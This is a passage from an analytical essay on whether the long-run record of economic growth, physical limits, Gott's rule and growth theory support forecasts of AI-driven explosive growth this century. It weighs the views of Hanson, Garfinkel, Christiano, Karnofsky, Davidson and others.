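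The writer Magnus Vinding gives more attention to the slowdown since the 1960s, during which the world economy's growth rate has nearly halved. He measures the slowdown in doublings of the economy, and it covers the last two or three, though it looks like only a small dip at the end of a ten-thousand-year chart. He thinks a better model would have growth peaking around 1960 and declining about as gradually as it rose. Growth has to peak at some point if the supply of useful innovations is finite. It might then keep falling slowly for a long time, without an explosion or a sudden stop.

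Part of the slowdown comes from lower birth rates, so not all of it is evidence that invention is running out, though Vinding thinks innovation per person has fallen too. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, offers another reason growth rates might fall. He found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, tends to rise by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first, but by only 1% after fifty years, when it has reached 200. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found the same pattern and showed that professional forecasts also fit it better than they fit growth by a fixed percentage.

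But the yearly gains in Philippon's long-run series became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so it does not show a single transition either. Anyone who uses additive growth to argue for steadiness also has to allow for occasional jumps.

### Which model deserves the higher prior

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel in the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He accepted Garfinkel's doubts about the population figures before 1500, but thought that discarding those figures mainly leaves people relying on their priors, and that continuous acceleration should have the higher prior probability.

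His first reason was that each of Hanson's models has eight adjustable parameters, while a simple hyperbolic curve has three. Extra parameters help a model fit almost any data better, so its better fit counts for less. Someone who finds "three exponential eras" as plausible as "one accelerating curve" still has to divide that probability among many more possible combinations of dates and rates. Hanson's average error was under 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, but Roodman notes that almost nobody in this literature specifies how the errors should behave. Without that, there is no agreed way to decide whether the better fit justifies five extra parameters.

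Christiano also thought noise could explain the apparent eras. A process that accelerates on average, with large random swings, will produce some long stretches of fast growth, which historians may later label revolutions. He had fitted curves to simulated growth of this kind and found that individual runs looked much like the historical record. The evidence weakens this part of his case most. Roodman built a model partly to test whether the Industrial Revolution could be ordinary noise around a smooth trend, and found that within the model it could not. Roodman mostly sided with Christiano, but accepted that growth may be better described as a series of episodes.

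Garfinkel based his own prior on the views of economic historians, who tend to think that foraging, farming and industrial societies worked differently. For instance, foragers could not accumulate draught animals and cleared fields as farmers did. Christiano accepted that the change from finding food to producing it could cause a jump in growth, but he was less willing to accept a jump for industry. He argued that many separate changes would normally happen at different times and add up to a smooth rise, unless something made them happen together. He also objected to dismissing population estimates as guesswork while trusting the historians' general impression of a revolution, which is guesswork too.

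Garfinkel replied that people can know that several changes happened together without knowing why. As an example of how they might be connected, he outlined the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which expanding trade made English wages unusually high. High wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and England had cheap coal to run them. Growth that had begun with trade was then driven by invention. Christiano answered that if growth was already speeding up before the machines arrived, that earlier speed-up was what he wanted to forecast.

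They also disagreed about the centuries after 1500. Christiano said that a model with a few eras of steady exponential growth fits this period terribly, because the growth rate kept rising. Garfinkel saw no reason why a transition lasting several centuries should look like one exponential taking over from another. He added that the Old World's population probably rose partly by fluke, because American crops such as maize and potatoes arrived there.

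The parameter argument is strong against Hanson's equations but weaker against Garfinkel's view that growth within each earlier era was probably too messy for any formula. His view is vague enough to avoid the penalty for extra parameters, but it also gives no particular reason to expect growth to stay steady. As Christiano pointed out, adding unexplained complications to the story of past accelerations brings one closer to saying that accelerations sometimes happen and another may happen soon.

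Christiano and Garfinkel disagreed less than the length of their argument suggests. Christiano summed up his reading of the historical record as "maybe, maybe not". Garfinkel said he found a phase transition about as plausible as noisy acceleration. He thought that if growth has come in jumps, a simple extrapolation from two past jumps should give more than a 50% chance of at least one more. But that estimate has no deadline, so a jump in the year 3000 would count.

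### Counting by centuries or by doublings

Estimating the probability of a transition this century requires a base rate, which depends on what counts as one opportunity for a transition. If each century counts as one opportunity, the base rate is the 2% per century mentioned earlier.

The alternative is to count doublings of the economy. On Kremer's figures, output doubled about five times between one million BC and 10,000 BC, if output per person stayed at subsistence. Roodman's figures add fifteen or sixteen doublings since then. Two transitions in roughly twenty doublings gives 10% per doubling. At 3% growth the economy doubles every 23 years or so, which is 4.3 doublings a century, and so

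chance of at least one transition in a century = 1 − 0.9^4.3 = about 36%

The same two events therefore give a prior probability of 36% if we count doublings and 2% if we don't. Reaching even odds takes a likelihood ratio of less than 2 from the first prior and 49 from the second. This difference is larger than any between Hanson and Garfinkel.

A clear advantage of counting by doublings is that the starting point matters less. If the calendar count also goes back a million years, the base rate falls from 2% a century to 0.02%. If the count of doublings leaves out the foraging era, the rate rises only from 10% to about 13% per doubling. Size may also matter, since Hanson suggests that a larger economy might have more chances to discover a new way of growing. Christiano expects a shorter wait for an acceleration when the economy is growing faster. But two events are too few to test either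 idea.

Anyone who counts doublings also has to give recent history more weight. Sixty years of slowing growth are a tiny part of ten thousand years, but they cover two or three of about twenty doublings. The lack of a jump is unsurprising, since if each doubling has a 10% chance of one, the chance of seeing none in two or three doublings is about 75%. The falling growth rate is stronger evidence, because under a model of continuous acceleration it should have been rising. Christiano conceded that decades of stagnation should raise the probability of more stagnation.

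The base rate also depends on the size of the event. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology and industry, reports that Philippon briefly suggests a 0.5% to 1% chance each year of a new break in productivity growth, or 39% to 63% a century. The blog objects that such breaks ought to become more frequent over time, which would raise the figure further. But these breaks correspond to changes such as the railways and the electrification of factories. Transformative AI has to match the whole Industrial Revolution, so a base rate for smaller changes is too high for it.

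### Whether Karnofsky needs continuous acceleration

Karnofsky discussed the dispute in *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. His best guess was that the record fits continuous acceleration reasonably well, though ambiguously, but he was far from confident. He thought either continuous acceleration or a series of growth modes would be enough to answer people who demand very strong evidence for transformative AI because they believe growth has always been constant. His case would be "a bit weaker" with growth modes.

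He is right to reject that particular objection. It depends on constant growth being the normal state of the economy, which is not the case under either description. It makes little difference here whether growth rose a hundredfold smoothly or in two jumps.

He also wrote that if continuous acceleration turned out to be wrong, a good replacement would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century. This claim has much less support. He had in mind Hanson's extrapolation, which depends on two transitions and gives dates from 1976 to 2120 in the version Hanson prefers. Karnofsky admitted there are no very strong reasons to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern. Without one, the two past transitions make a third possible but don't indicate when it would come.

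He did not discuss the case of a single transition followed by slow decline. The narrow reply still holds in that case, because growth has changed enormously at least once. Simply counting jumps would also still give a fairly high probability of another, about 25% a century, based on one jump in the fifteen or sixteen doublings since farming began. But this method is only reasonable if jumps are a kind of event that recurs. If growth rose because people removed obstacles that they can remove only once, and has been falling since the 1960s as the gains run out, a single past jump gives little reason to expect another. Someone who holds that view can agree that the present is extraordinary and still expect growth to become more ordinary. The growth record would then give almost no support to Karnofsky's stronger claim that something as momentous as transformative AI is somewhat likely this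 century, even before anyone examines AI.

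## Whether present growth can last

Karnofsky also has an argument that does not depend on the shape of past growth. In *This Can't Go On*, he points out that growth of even 2% a year leads to physically absurd results within a few thousand years. If so, the present period of steady growth has to end. The implications for this century depend on when and how that growth ends.

### Running out of atoms

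Karnofsky's calculation follows one by Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*. Hanson supposed that the world economy kept doubling every fifteen years for ten thousand years, which would multiply it by about 10^200. In the passage that Econlib (2009) quotes, he put the number of atoms in our galaxy at about 10^70. Since the world has roughly ten billion people, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

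Doubling every fifteen years means growth of 4.7% a year, which is faster than the world economy has grown this century. Karnofsky used 2% instead, his estimate for the richest countries, which cannot grow by catching up with anyone else. His version runs as follows:

- At 2% a year, the economy doubles about every 35 years.
- After 8,200 years it is 1.02^8200 times its present size, or about 3 × 10^70.
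- The galaxy has at most about 5 × 10^69 atoms. This takes the highest estimate of its mass that Karnofsky found and treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest atom.
- Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's whole world economy.

Reaching other galaxies would not help, because nobody could get to them within 8,200 years without travelling faster than light. Errors in the atom count hardly matter either, since ten times as many atoms would allow only 116 more years of growth at 2%. The growth rate matters more. At 3.7%, the economy would reach the same size in about 4,500 years.

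### Running out of energy

The physicist Tom Murphy made a similar calculation for energy on his blog, Do the Math. Energy use in the United States had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. Murphy lowered this to 2.3%, which conveniently gives a tenfold increase every century, and started from world consumption of 12 terawatts.

| Energy source | Years until demand exceeds it |
|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land, 20% efficient | 275 |
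| All the sunlight reaching Earth's surface, at 100% efficiency | 400 |
| The entire output of the sun | 1,350 |
| All 100 billion stars in the Milky Way | 2,450 |

Even with nuclear fusion, steady growth in energy use on the planet's surface would produce enough heat to make conditions unbearable in a few hundred years. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever its source, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space.

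Murphy called his assumptions deeply flawed, and said that energy use would probably stop growing so fast if the population stabilised. In a later update, which appears alongside Do the Math's *Personal Energy Cubes*, he acknowledged that American energy use had clearly departed from exponential growth in recent decades. His calculation is still sound as a limit on energy, but it limits the economy only if people cannot keep getting more value from each unit of energy, a question Murphy left for another post.

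### Whether value needs atoms

The atom calculation has the same gap. Economic output is a sum of what people pay for things, and a better song or medicine need not contain more atoms than a worse one. The economist Bryan Caplan made this point against Hanson on Econlib by imagining a universe with one person and one very good virtual reality machine. The person is a god inside the machine, so his life could be extraordinarily good even though the universe has almost nothing in it.

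Some of Karnofsky's readers raised the same objection, and he answered it in a follow-up post, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He accepted that a single experience could in theory be worth 10^71 times the world's yearly output, then asked what it would mean to value anything that much. Someone who did and was indifferent to risk would gladly accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having the experience. If the galaxy had one person for every atom and all of them took the gamble, they would probably all die.

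He also tried assuming much better lives. Suppose the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, a "perfect year" consists entirely of such seconds, and every atom in the galaxy is a person having a perfect year. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky's figure is 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) After another 1,200 years, each atom's year would have to be worth some 20 billion perfect years.

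The gamble is the weaker part of this reply. Output per person rose almost fourteenfold between 1820 and 2020, but few people would accept a 13 in 14 chance of death to avoid living on an 1820 income. Karnofsky calls the assumption about risk "iffy". Measured growth also does not have to track value in the way he needs. Statisticians usually compare output between nearby years and link the changes, so a long chain of 2% increases does not imply that anyone would value the final year's goods 10^71 times as much as the first year's. Karnofsky avoids this problem by specifying "really real" growth, in which people get 2% more of whatever is valuable every year. His limit then applies to value and might not appear in official statistics.

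He says he never meant to prove such growth impossible. His better argument is that there is little reason to expect it. The only positive reason is that the trend has lasted a couple of centuries, which is a poor basis for projecting it over another eighty centuries. This makes it very likely that present growth will end at some point, but it does not give a reliable date.

### How little an upper limit says about this century

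Someone who doubts that AI will transform the world by 2100 needs present growth to last only until then, which neither the 8,200-year limit nor Murphy's energy limit rules out. Growth of 2% a year would make the economy a little over four times as large by 2100. Even if energy use grew at Murphy's rate, it would still be less than a hundredth of what his land-based solar panels could supply.

If present growth must end within the next 82 centuries, and each century is equally likely to contain the end, the probability that it ends this century is 1 in 82, or about 1.2%. Raising that to even odds would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81. Using Murphy's 2,500 years instead gives a probability of 4%. Both figures cover every kind of ending, so the probability of an ending caused by AI must be lower.

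Karnofsky concludes from the limit that this is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time, which would make it unusual if civilisation lasts a million years. But the limit gives no reason to expect growth to change in this century rather than in any of the next eighty.

Growth could slow so gradually that the people living through it never notice a turning point. If the growth rate started at 2% and halved every century, the economy would level off at about 17 times its present size. If output instead rose each year by a fixed amount, equal to 2% of today's output, it would be only 165 times as large after 8,200 years. Both are far below 10^70 times today's output.

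### Gott's rule

A different way of estimating when things end gives a much higher probability for this century. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed it in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, by the physicist Caves (2000), quotes Gott's account of how he came to it. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He saw no reason to think his visit fell at a special point in the Wall's existence, so he gave it a 50% chance of falling in the middle half. In that case the Wall would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

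The general rule follows from the same reasoning. If an observer arrives at a random point in something's total lifetime, there is a probability of 1/(1 + Y) that no more than that fraction of the lifetime has passed. When that is so, the future is at least Y times as long as the past. Hence

chance of lasting at least Y times its present age = 1 / (1 + Y)

For a growth regime that is 200 years old, another century means Y = 0.5. The chance of surviving that long is 1/1.5, or two-thirds, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the regime ends within 100 years. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 2 would raise that to even odds. The rule gives the regime just a 1 in 42 chance of lasting another 8,200 years, so the one-in-three result depends on the regime's short past and hardly at all on the supply of atoms.

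Counting in doublings instead of years makes little difference to the estimate. The economy has doubled between six and seven times since 1820, and at 3% growth it would double another 4.3 times in the next century, which puts the chance that the current growth regime ends in that time at about 39%. The choice of starting date matters far more. If the regime began in 1950, the chance of its ending within a century is 57%. For farming-based civilisation, which is 12,000 years old, the chance is below 1%.

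Caves's main objection to Gott's rule is that it ignores everything people know about a thing except its age. The rule gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150. It also makes the forecast for a radioactive atom depend on the atom's age, although an atom that has survived for fifteen minutes is no more likely to last another hour than one that has survived for a second.

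Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, explains where the derivation fails. A dog picked at random without regard to age has an even chance of being in the first half of its life. But once forecasters know the dog's age, they have to rely on what they already believed about how long dogs live, excluding any lifespan shorter than that age. The result agrees with Gott's rule for every age only if the prior probability of a total lifetime T falls in proportion to 1/T², which means that no particular length of time stands out. Caves therefore accepts the rule when nobody can identify a relevant time scale.

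To test Gott's confidence, Caves offered him a $1,000 bet on each of six dogs over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching twice its age, and Caves offered him odds of two to one. Gott told Physics World that the bet was biased against his theory, and added, "I don't do bets." Caves would have won all six. Gott has kept defending the rule, and in *Longevity of the human spaceflight program* (2007) he counts the runs of Broadway shows among its successful predictions. But success across a mixed group of shows does not justify applying the rule to a single case about which people know much more than its age.

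Economic growth is such a case. Murphy's heat limit is a few centuries away if energy use keeps growing, the United Nations expects the population to peak in 2084, and growth has slowed since the 1960s. The one-in-three figure is therefore a rough starting point at best, and it covers every way the regime could end, including the gradual slowdown that may already have begun.

### Stagnation, explosion or collapse

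Karnofsky's longer chart shows three ways present growth could end, which he calls stagnation, explosion and collapse. In an explosion, the economy might double every year, month or even hour. After a collapse, civilisation would never again reach today's level of growth.

Physical limits mean that 2% growth cannot last for 8,200 years, but this is equally compatible with all three outcomes, so it does not favour any of them. It counts only against the view that present growth will continue indefinitely. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* even uses Hanson's calculation to argue that growth rates will fall to near zero.

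Explosive growth would reach the same limits sooner. Karnofsky estimates that an economy that doubled every year could keep growing for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for at most 20. Either economy would then stagnate at an enormous size.

Karnofsky thinks stagnation is not the most likely future, but he bases this on the historical chart, which shows growth accelerating, and on Roodman's extrapolation of that curve. The atom calculation gives anyone who doubts the curve no independent reason to expect explosive growth.

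In his follow-up post, Karnofsky argues that an economy worth many of today's economies per atom would need a deep understanding of what people value and how to arrange matter to provide it. He thinks people with this understanding would approach the limits quickly instead of growing by 2% a year for thousands of years. This is a plausible account of how an economy would get close to the limits, if it ever did, but it does not show that the economy will get there or that the necessary discoveries will come this century.

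Karnofsky takes the possibility of collapse from separate work on nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and AI, and says that the charts do not suggest it. The historian Ian Morris told 80,000 Hours that development has stagnated or fallen for centuries at a time in many places. Those declines show that growth can reverse, but they were not the permanent worldwide collapse Karnofsky has in mind.

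### Great change without faster growth

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the world economy would change enormously even if growth did not speed up. At 3.5% a year, which he gave as the medium-term average, output would be about 31 times as large after a century, or about five doublings, compared with six or seven since 1820. At 2% a year, output would be only about seven times as large, so Wiblin's figure depends on poorer countries continuing to catch up.

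Morris argued that simply scaling up the present economy cannot bring it to such a size, because there are not enough of the resources it now uses. He said a band of foragers could have understood the idea of thirty times as much output, but not the villages, ploughs and kings that came with it. The comparison makes it plausible that a thirtyfold increase would change how people live, but it cannot show what would produce the increase.

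If the economy keeps growing at an ordinary 3.5% a year, it will be about thirty times larger in a hundred years. This weakens one doubt about transformative AI, that the world could not possibly change so much in a century. But a skeptic can accept the thirtyfold increase and expect it to come from many technologies, with AI as only one of them.

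## What growth theory adds to the record

A chart of past growth shows that the growth rate rose but not why, so it isn't enough to judge whether the rate could rise that way again. Economists who study growth over thousands of years have proposed that a feedback loop between population and ideas caused the rise. Their models can also explain why growth stopped speeding up in the twentieth century.

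### People, ideas and output

Where food is scarce, extra output keeps more people alive. More people come up with more ideas, such as a better plough or a safer way to store grain. These ideas raise output, which feeds still more people.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much extra output a society gets from its extra people, tools and ideas. Suppose that output Y depends on technology A, capital K (tools, machines and buildings) and labour L:

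Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

If capital and labour both double and technology stays the same, output doubles, because a society could copy every farm and workshop and staff the copies with the new people. Each copied farm needs its own ox but can use the original farm's method of ploughing, so the copies need no new ideas. If technology also improves, output therefore more than doubles.

The size of that improvement depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, cite an estimate for the modern American economy in which technology grows by about 0.32% for every 1% growth in research effort. Doubling research effort then raises technology by about 25%. If capital, labour and research effort all double, output becomes

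1.25 × 2 = 2.5 times as large

Suppose society always invests the same share of its output in each input. It now has 2.5 times as much output to invest in inputs that are only twice as large, so the inputs grow about 25% faster than before. They reach the next doubling sooner, and growth speeds up again. This mechanism produces the hyperbolic growth of the fitted curves. The numbers are only an illustration, since there are no measurements of research effort from periods as early as the Bronze Age.

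Land weakens the loop because people cannot make more of it. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, worked out the conditions for accelerating growth in several models, including Kremer's, which has land as a fixed input. With modern returns to research, growth in Kremer's model accelerates if land's share of output is below about 32%. Kremer's high estimate for that share was a third, at which growth would just fail to accelerate.

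Kremer also tested the loop against history. He compared five places that had no contact with one another after about 10,000 BC: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the places with the most people at the start should have had the best technology by 1500. The rankings by initial population and by later technology matched exactly, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening by luck. But as Davidson notes, Eurasia seems to have had more plants and animals that people could domesticate than Australia did, and that alone might explain why Australians did not take up farming as early.

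He concluded that the loop probably played an important part in long-run growth but does not fully explain it, because it does not account well for the abrupt change around the Industrial Revolution. The economist Anton Korinek, who reviewed a draft of the report, preferred to explain that change as a break in how the economy worked. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek also warned against trusting smooth curves through events that nobody fully understands. For example, living things stayed microscopic for billions of years and then grew larger until there were dinosaurs. Extrapolating that trend would lead us to expect animals tall enough to reach the moon by now.

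### Why growth stopped speeding up

The fall in birth rates that made the doomsday forecast wrong began in the richer countries around 1880. With this demographic transition, extra output began to make people richer instead of increasing the population.

The production function shows why this matters. If capital and research effort double but labour stays fixed, output becomes

1.25 × 2^0.4 = 1.65 times as large

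Output has now grown less than the inputs, so with the next round of investment the inputs grow about 18% more slowly than before. Growth fades unless something outside the loop keeps it going.

In semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones set out in 1995, the outside force is population growth. Research produces the ideas, but each further 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the last, so the number of researchers has to keep rising for technology to grow at a steady rate. This fits the past 80 years, in which the number of researchers grew exponentially while income per person in the leading economies grew at a roughly constant rate.

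With the figures above, if research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by about 1.3%. Capital builds up as well, so output per person grows by about 2%. A country can move a larger share of its people into research for a while, but in the long run the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population. If both grow by 1% a year, output per person grows by only about 0.5%. If the population stops growing, output per person eventually stops growing too. The theory predicts a long slowdown this century, as the world's population approaches its projected peak.

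Davidson thought it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of recent times. He also considered whether acceleration ended because ideas became much harder to find, rather than because families became smaller. In the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating even as ideas became harder to find, if higher output had still led to more people. Without that link between output and population, acceleration would have stopped even if ideas had been much easier to find. He still regarded the question as open.

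These models also give little support to the belief that steady growth is normal. In most of them, growth stays at a constant rate only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and otherwise it speeds up or dies away. Korinek gave this less weight, because any theory that makes predictions, including Newton's, imposes exact conditions. He thinks they should be judged by whether they are plausible and fit the evidence. One such condition is that population grows at a constant rate, and this is already ceasing to hold.

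### AI as a new supply of labour

Suppose companies could build machines that do any job a person can, for less money. Labour in the production function would then be the number of people plus the number of these machines. An economy with more output could build more machines, so labour would again grow with output. In the example, doubling the inputs would again multiply output by 2.5 instead of 1.65, and growth would accelerate. The theory that predicts stagnation when the supply of labour depends on birth rates therefore predicts explosive growth when companies can manufacture labour.

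AI could have a large effect on growth without inventing anything. In their review of economic models of AI, Trammell and Korinek distinguish models in which AI lets capital "self-replicate" from those in which it also lets capital "self-improve". With self-replication alone, machines can build more machines, and growth can become very fast even if technology does not improve.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how cheap AI workers would have to be for this to happen. Using a guess at how much computation a human brain performs, they put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000. In their model, which has no technological progress, growth would then exceed 30% a year if the economy saved about 20% of its output, as Western countries have done in the past. But by their formula, the same growth would require saving about 53% of output if an AI worker cost $60,000, and all of it at $150,000. Epoch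 AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their review, acknowledges that the computation needed is highly uncertain and that the extra cost of robots is unclear.

### How likely economists think an explosion is

Davidson's colleague Cotra had estimated about an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100, using a definition that requires much faster economic growth. To see whether economics gives a strong reason to dismiss such a high figure, Davidson estimated the chance of explosive growth (more than 30% a year) by 2100.

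Davidson thought it more than 30% likely that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and more than one-third likely that growth would then explode. Multiplying the two gives a probability of more than 10%. Elsewhere in the report, he put the chance at about 30%. The figures are compatible, because "more than 10%" is only a lower bound, but they give very different impressions. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but Davidson does not. He expected growth to slow without such AI.

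Davidson was partly convinced by the objection that an approaching growth explosion should show up in economic data. The economist William Nordhaus had proposed seven tests for this, using American figures on productivity, wages and capital. Five showed no sign of an explosion, and the other two suggested very slow movement towards one, perhaps around 2100. Davidson therefore lowered his probability of an explosion before 2040, but not his probability for the second half of the century. Nordhaus's data ended in 2014, so they provide little evidence about recent AI.

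Another reviewer, the economist Benjamin Jones, considered 30% growth very unlikely. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, he objected to the argument that growth might rise tenfold again because it had already risen from 0.3% to 3%. The ratio depends on the premodern rate, which could have been 0.03% or zero. He thought it safer to say that growth had risen by about three percentage points, which is no precedent for a rise of 27. Davidson repeated his point that economists of earlier centuries could have ruled out 3% growth in the same way. That keeps 30% growth possible but gives no reason to expect it.

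Jones also described what such growth would involve. After 25 years of 30% annual growth, people would be about 700 times as rich (he rounded this to 1,000). Companies would have to replace most of their equipment every few years, while the owners of the old equipment and the workers who used it lobbied governments to stop them. Scientists would still have to wait for experiments, and if an AI system needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, someone would have to build it. Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a century of it.

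In *Comments from reviewer*, an unnamed reviewer reached a similar view by considering demand. At 30% growth, average output per person would reach $4 billion a year in about 46 years. The reviewer doubted that people could consume much more than that, but thought it conceivable that explosive growth could last a few decades.

Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Open Philanthropy, where Davidson worked, also supported their review, so the two estimates are not fully independent. Erdil and Besiroglu identified three possible drivers: AI labour could restore the feedback loop, the number of AI workers could grow very quickly, and rapid automation could produce a surge in output.

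They then examined nine counterarguments, including regulation, the difficulty of aligning AI with human aims, slow automation, shortages of inputs such as land and energy, physical limits, and people's preference for goods and services that humans produce. They found that none of the nine decisively rules out explosive growth. With many of them, it is unclear how much growth would still be possible. An energy shortage, for instance, might cap growth at 5% a year or only at 50%. Regulation could keep growth down, but probably only if governments coordinated worldwide for a long time.

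A 50% chance still seems high for a result that depends on extending models far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them, which Erdil and Besiroglu caution about. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) judged both reports useful as thought experiments but limited in method.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

The main economic objection to explosive growth is that AI may automate many tasks without automating all of them. In Davidson's example, machines make bread and cheese almost instantly but a person still has to assemble the sandwiches, so output is limited by how fast that person works.

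The same thing has happened to whole economies. Farming once made up about half of output in today's advanced economies. It now makes up only a couple of percent, even though a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine in 2018. Food became cheap, and people spent their money on things that were still hard to produce. Benjamin Jones expects AI to make the work it does well cheap in the same way, so that growth depends on the work it does badly.

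Suppose the economy consists of two equally important groups of tasks. Machines do the tasks in group a and people do those in group b. The groups are complementary, so more of one is a poor substitute for the other:

output = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

Both groups start at 1, which makes total output 1. Now let the machines improve while the people stay the same.

| Output of machine tasks | Total output | Share of spending on machine tasks |
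|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| no limit | 2 | 0% |

A tenfold improvement in half of all tasks raises total output by 82%, and further improvement in those tasks, however good the machines become, adds at most another 10%.

The speed of the improvement also matters. If the tenfold gain takes twenty years, it adds about 3% a year to output. If it takes two years, output grows by about 35% a year, which is explosive growth while it lasts. This is the sudden surge that Erdil and Besiroglu had in mind. Bottlenecks limit the eventual size of the gain, but they do not prevent part of it from arriving very quickly.

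The most detailed recent version of the objection is Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and output from the other tasks did not change, then

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

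Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. The table above uses σ = 0.5, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. They also note that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has increased enormously.

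With σ = 0.3, infinite productivity at cognitive tasks worth a third of GDP would raise output by only about 19%. This assumes that the people who used to do those tasks then produce nothing. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and doubled the amount of that work, the gain in the same model would be about 48%, which is still not explosive growth.

The result also depends on σ. Benjamin Jones said that income would rise by 50% if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, while Davidson said that output would quadruple. The formula gives Jones's answer if σ is about 0.37 and Davidson's if it is two-thirds. Neither value is unreasonable, so the theory alone does not determine how much a few bottlenecks would limit output.

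Jones and Tonetti also estimated how much past growth came from automation. By their estimate, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the American private sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. To reach these figures, they asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half the rate implied by ChatGPT's answers, the gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement in the private sector could be as small as 0.1 percentage points a year.

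They then simulated the future in two ways. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. For about 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines will eventually be able to do every task.

In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. According to the paper's subtitle, weak links "tame" the growth explosion, but in this simulation they only delay it by a few decades. Which simulation is more plausible depends largely on how fast AI will improve, and that can't be settled by growth theory.

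### Replies to the weak-links argument

Coey (2026) answered an earlier version of the paper in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. His most persuasive point is that the model spreads new ideas across all tasks, while real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where profits would be largest. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers and no way for advances in AI to speed up further work on AI. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them, so it is still unclear how much they would alter the result.

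In another reply, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links will remain but expects that after 2030 most of them will involve things like energy instead of human labour, because robots' remaining problems are mainly ordinary engineering. If this forecast is right, human labour will no longer limit growth, but the supply of energy still will.

Davidson had already argued that people could redesign work to avoid a task that resists automation. He also doubted that a preference for human carers or priests would stop explosive growth, since any group without that preference could grow much faster than the rest. That argument works better for factories and laboratories, which one region can build for itself, than for services that people everywhere want other people to provide.

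The historical record so far supports the weak-links view. One participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* observed that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each transformed daily life while American growth stayed near 2% a year. Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects AI to speed up growth, but only after it has automated the vast majority of the weak links. None of the earlier technologies came close to doing every task, so they are good evidence only about partial automation.

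### What the argument gains

The growth record alone is compatible with a one-time transition. Growth theory identifies one remaining obstacle to faster growth, which is that extra output no longer produces extra workers. It therefore gives a specific reason why growth could accelerate again if that obstacle were removed.

But that reason applies only if AI can replace human labour across most of the economy, and Davidson says that models of accelerating growth deserve trust only in that case. Korinek agreed, and concluded that economists cannot use past growth to predict when such AI will arrive. They would need to find a slow, steady trend towards machines replacing labour, and he saw no clear sign of one in the data. Davidson therefore based his estimate of when advanced AI will arrive on other evidence, such as surveys of AI researchers and comparisons with the human brain.

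Korinek also described how AI could transform the world without much growth in measured output. National accounts count what people consume and invest. If AI systems used most of the new output and drove up the price of energy, human GDP might stagnate or fall.

People can accept the same growth record, the same theory and Davidson's one-third chance of an explosion if AI replaces human labour by 2100, and still reach very different forecasts. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of replacing human labour by then should put the chance of that explosion below 2%, while someone who gives it a 90% chance should put it at 30%.

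## The odds that any one century is special

Someone can accept that AI might one day speed up growth and still be suspicious of the claim that this will happen in their own lifetime. Only one of many centuries can be the most important in history, so the chance that it is this one looks tiny, however good the arguments sound.

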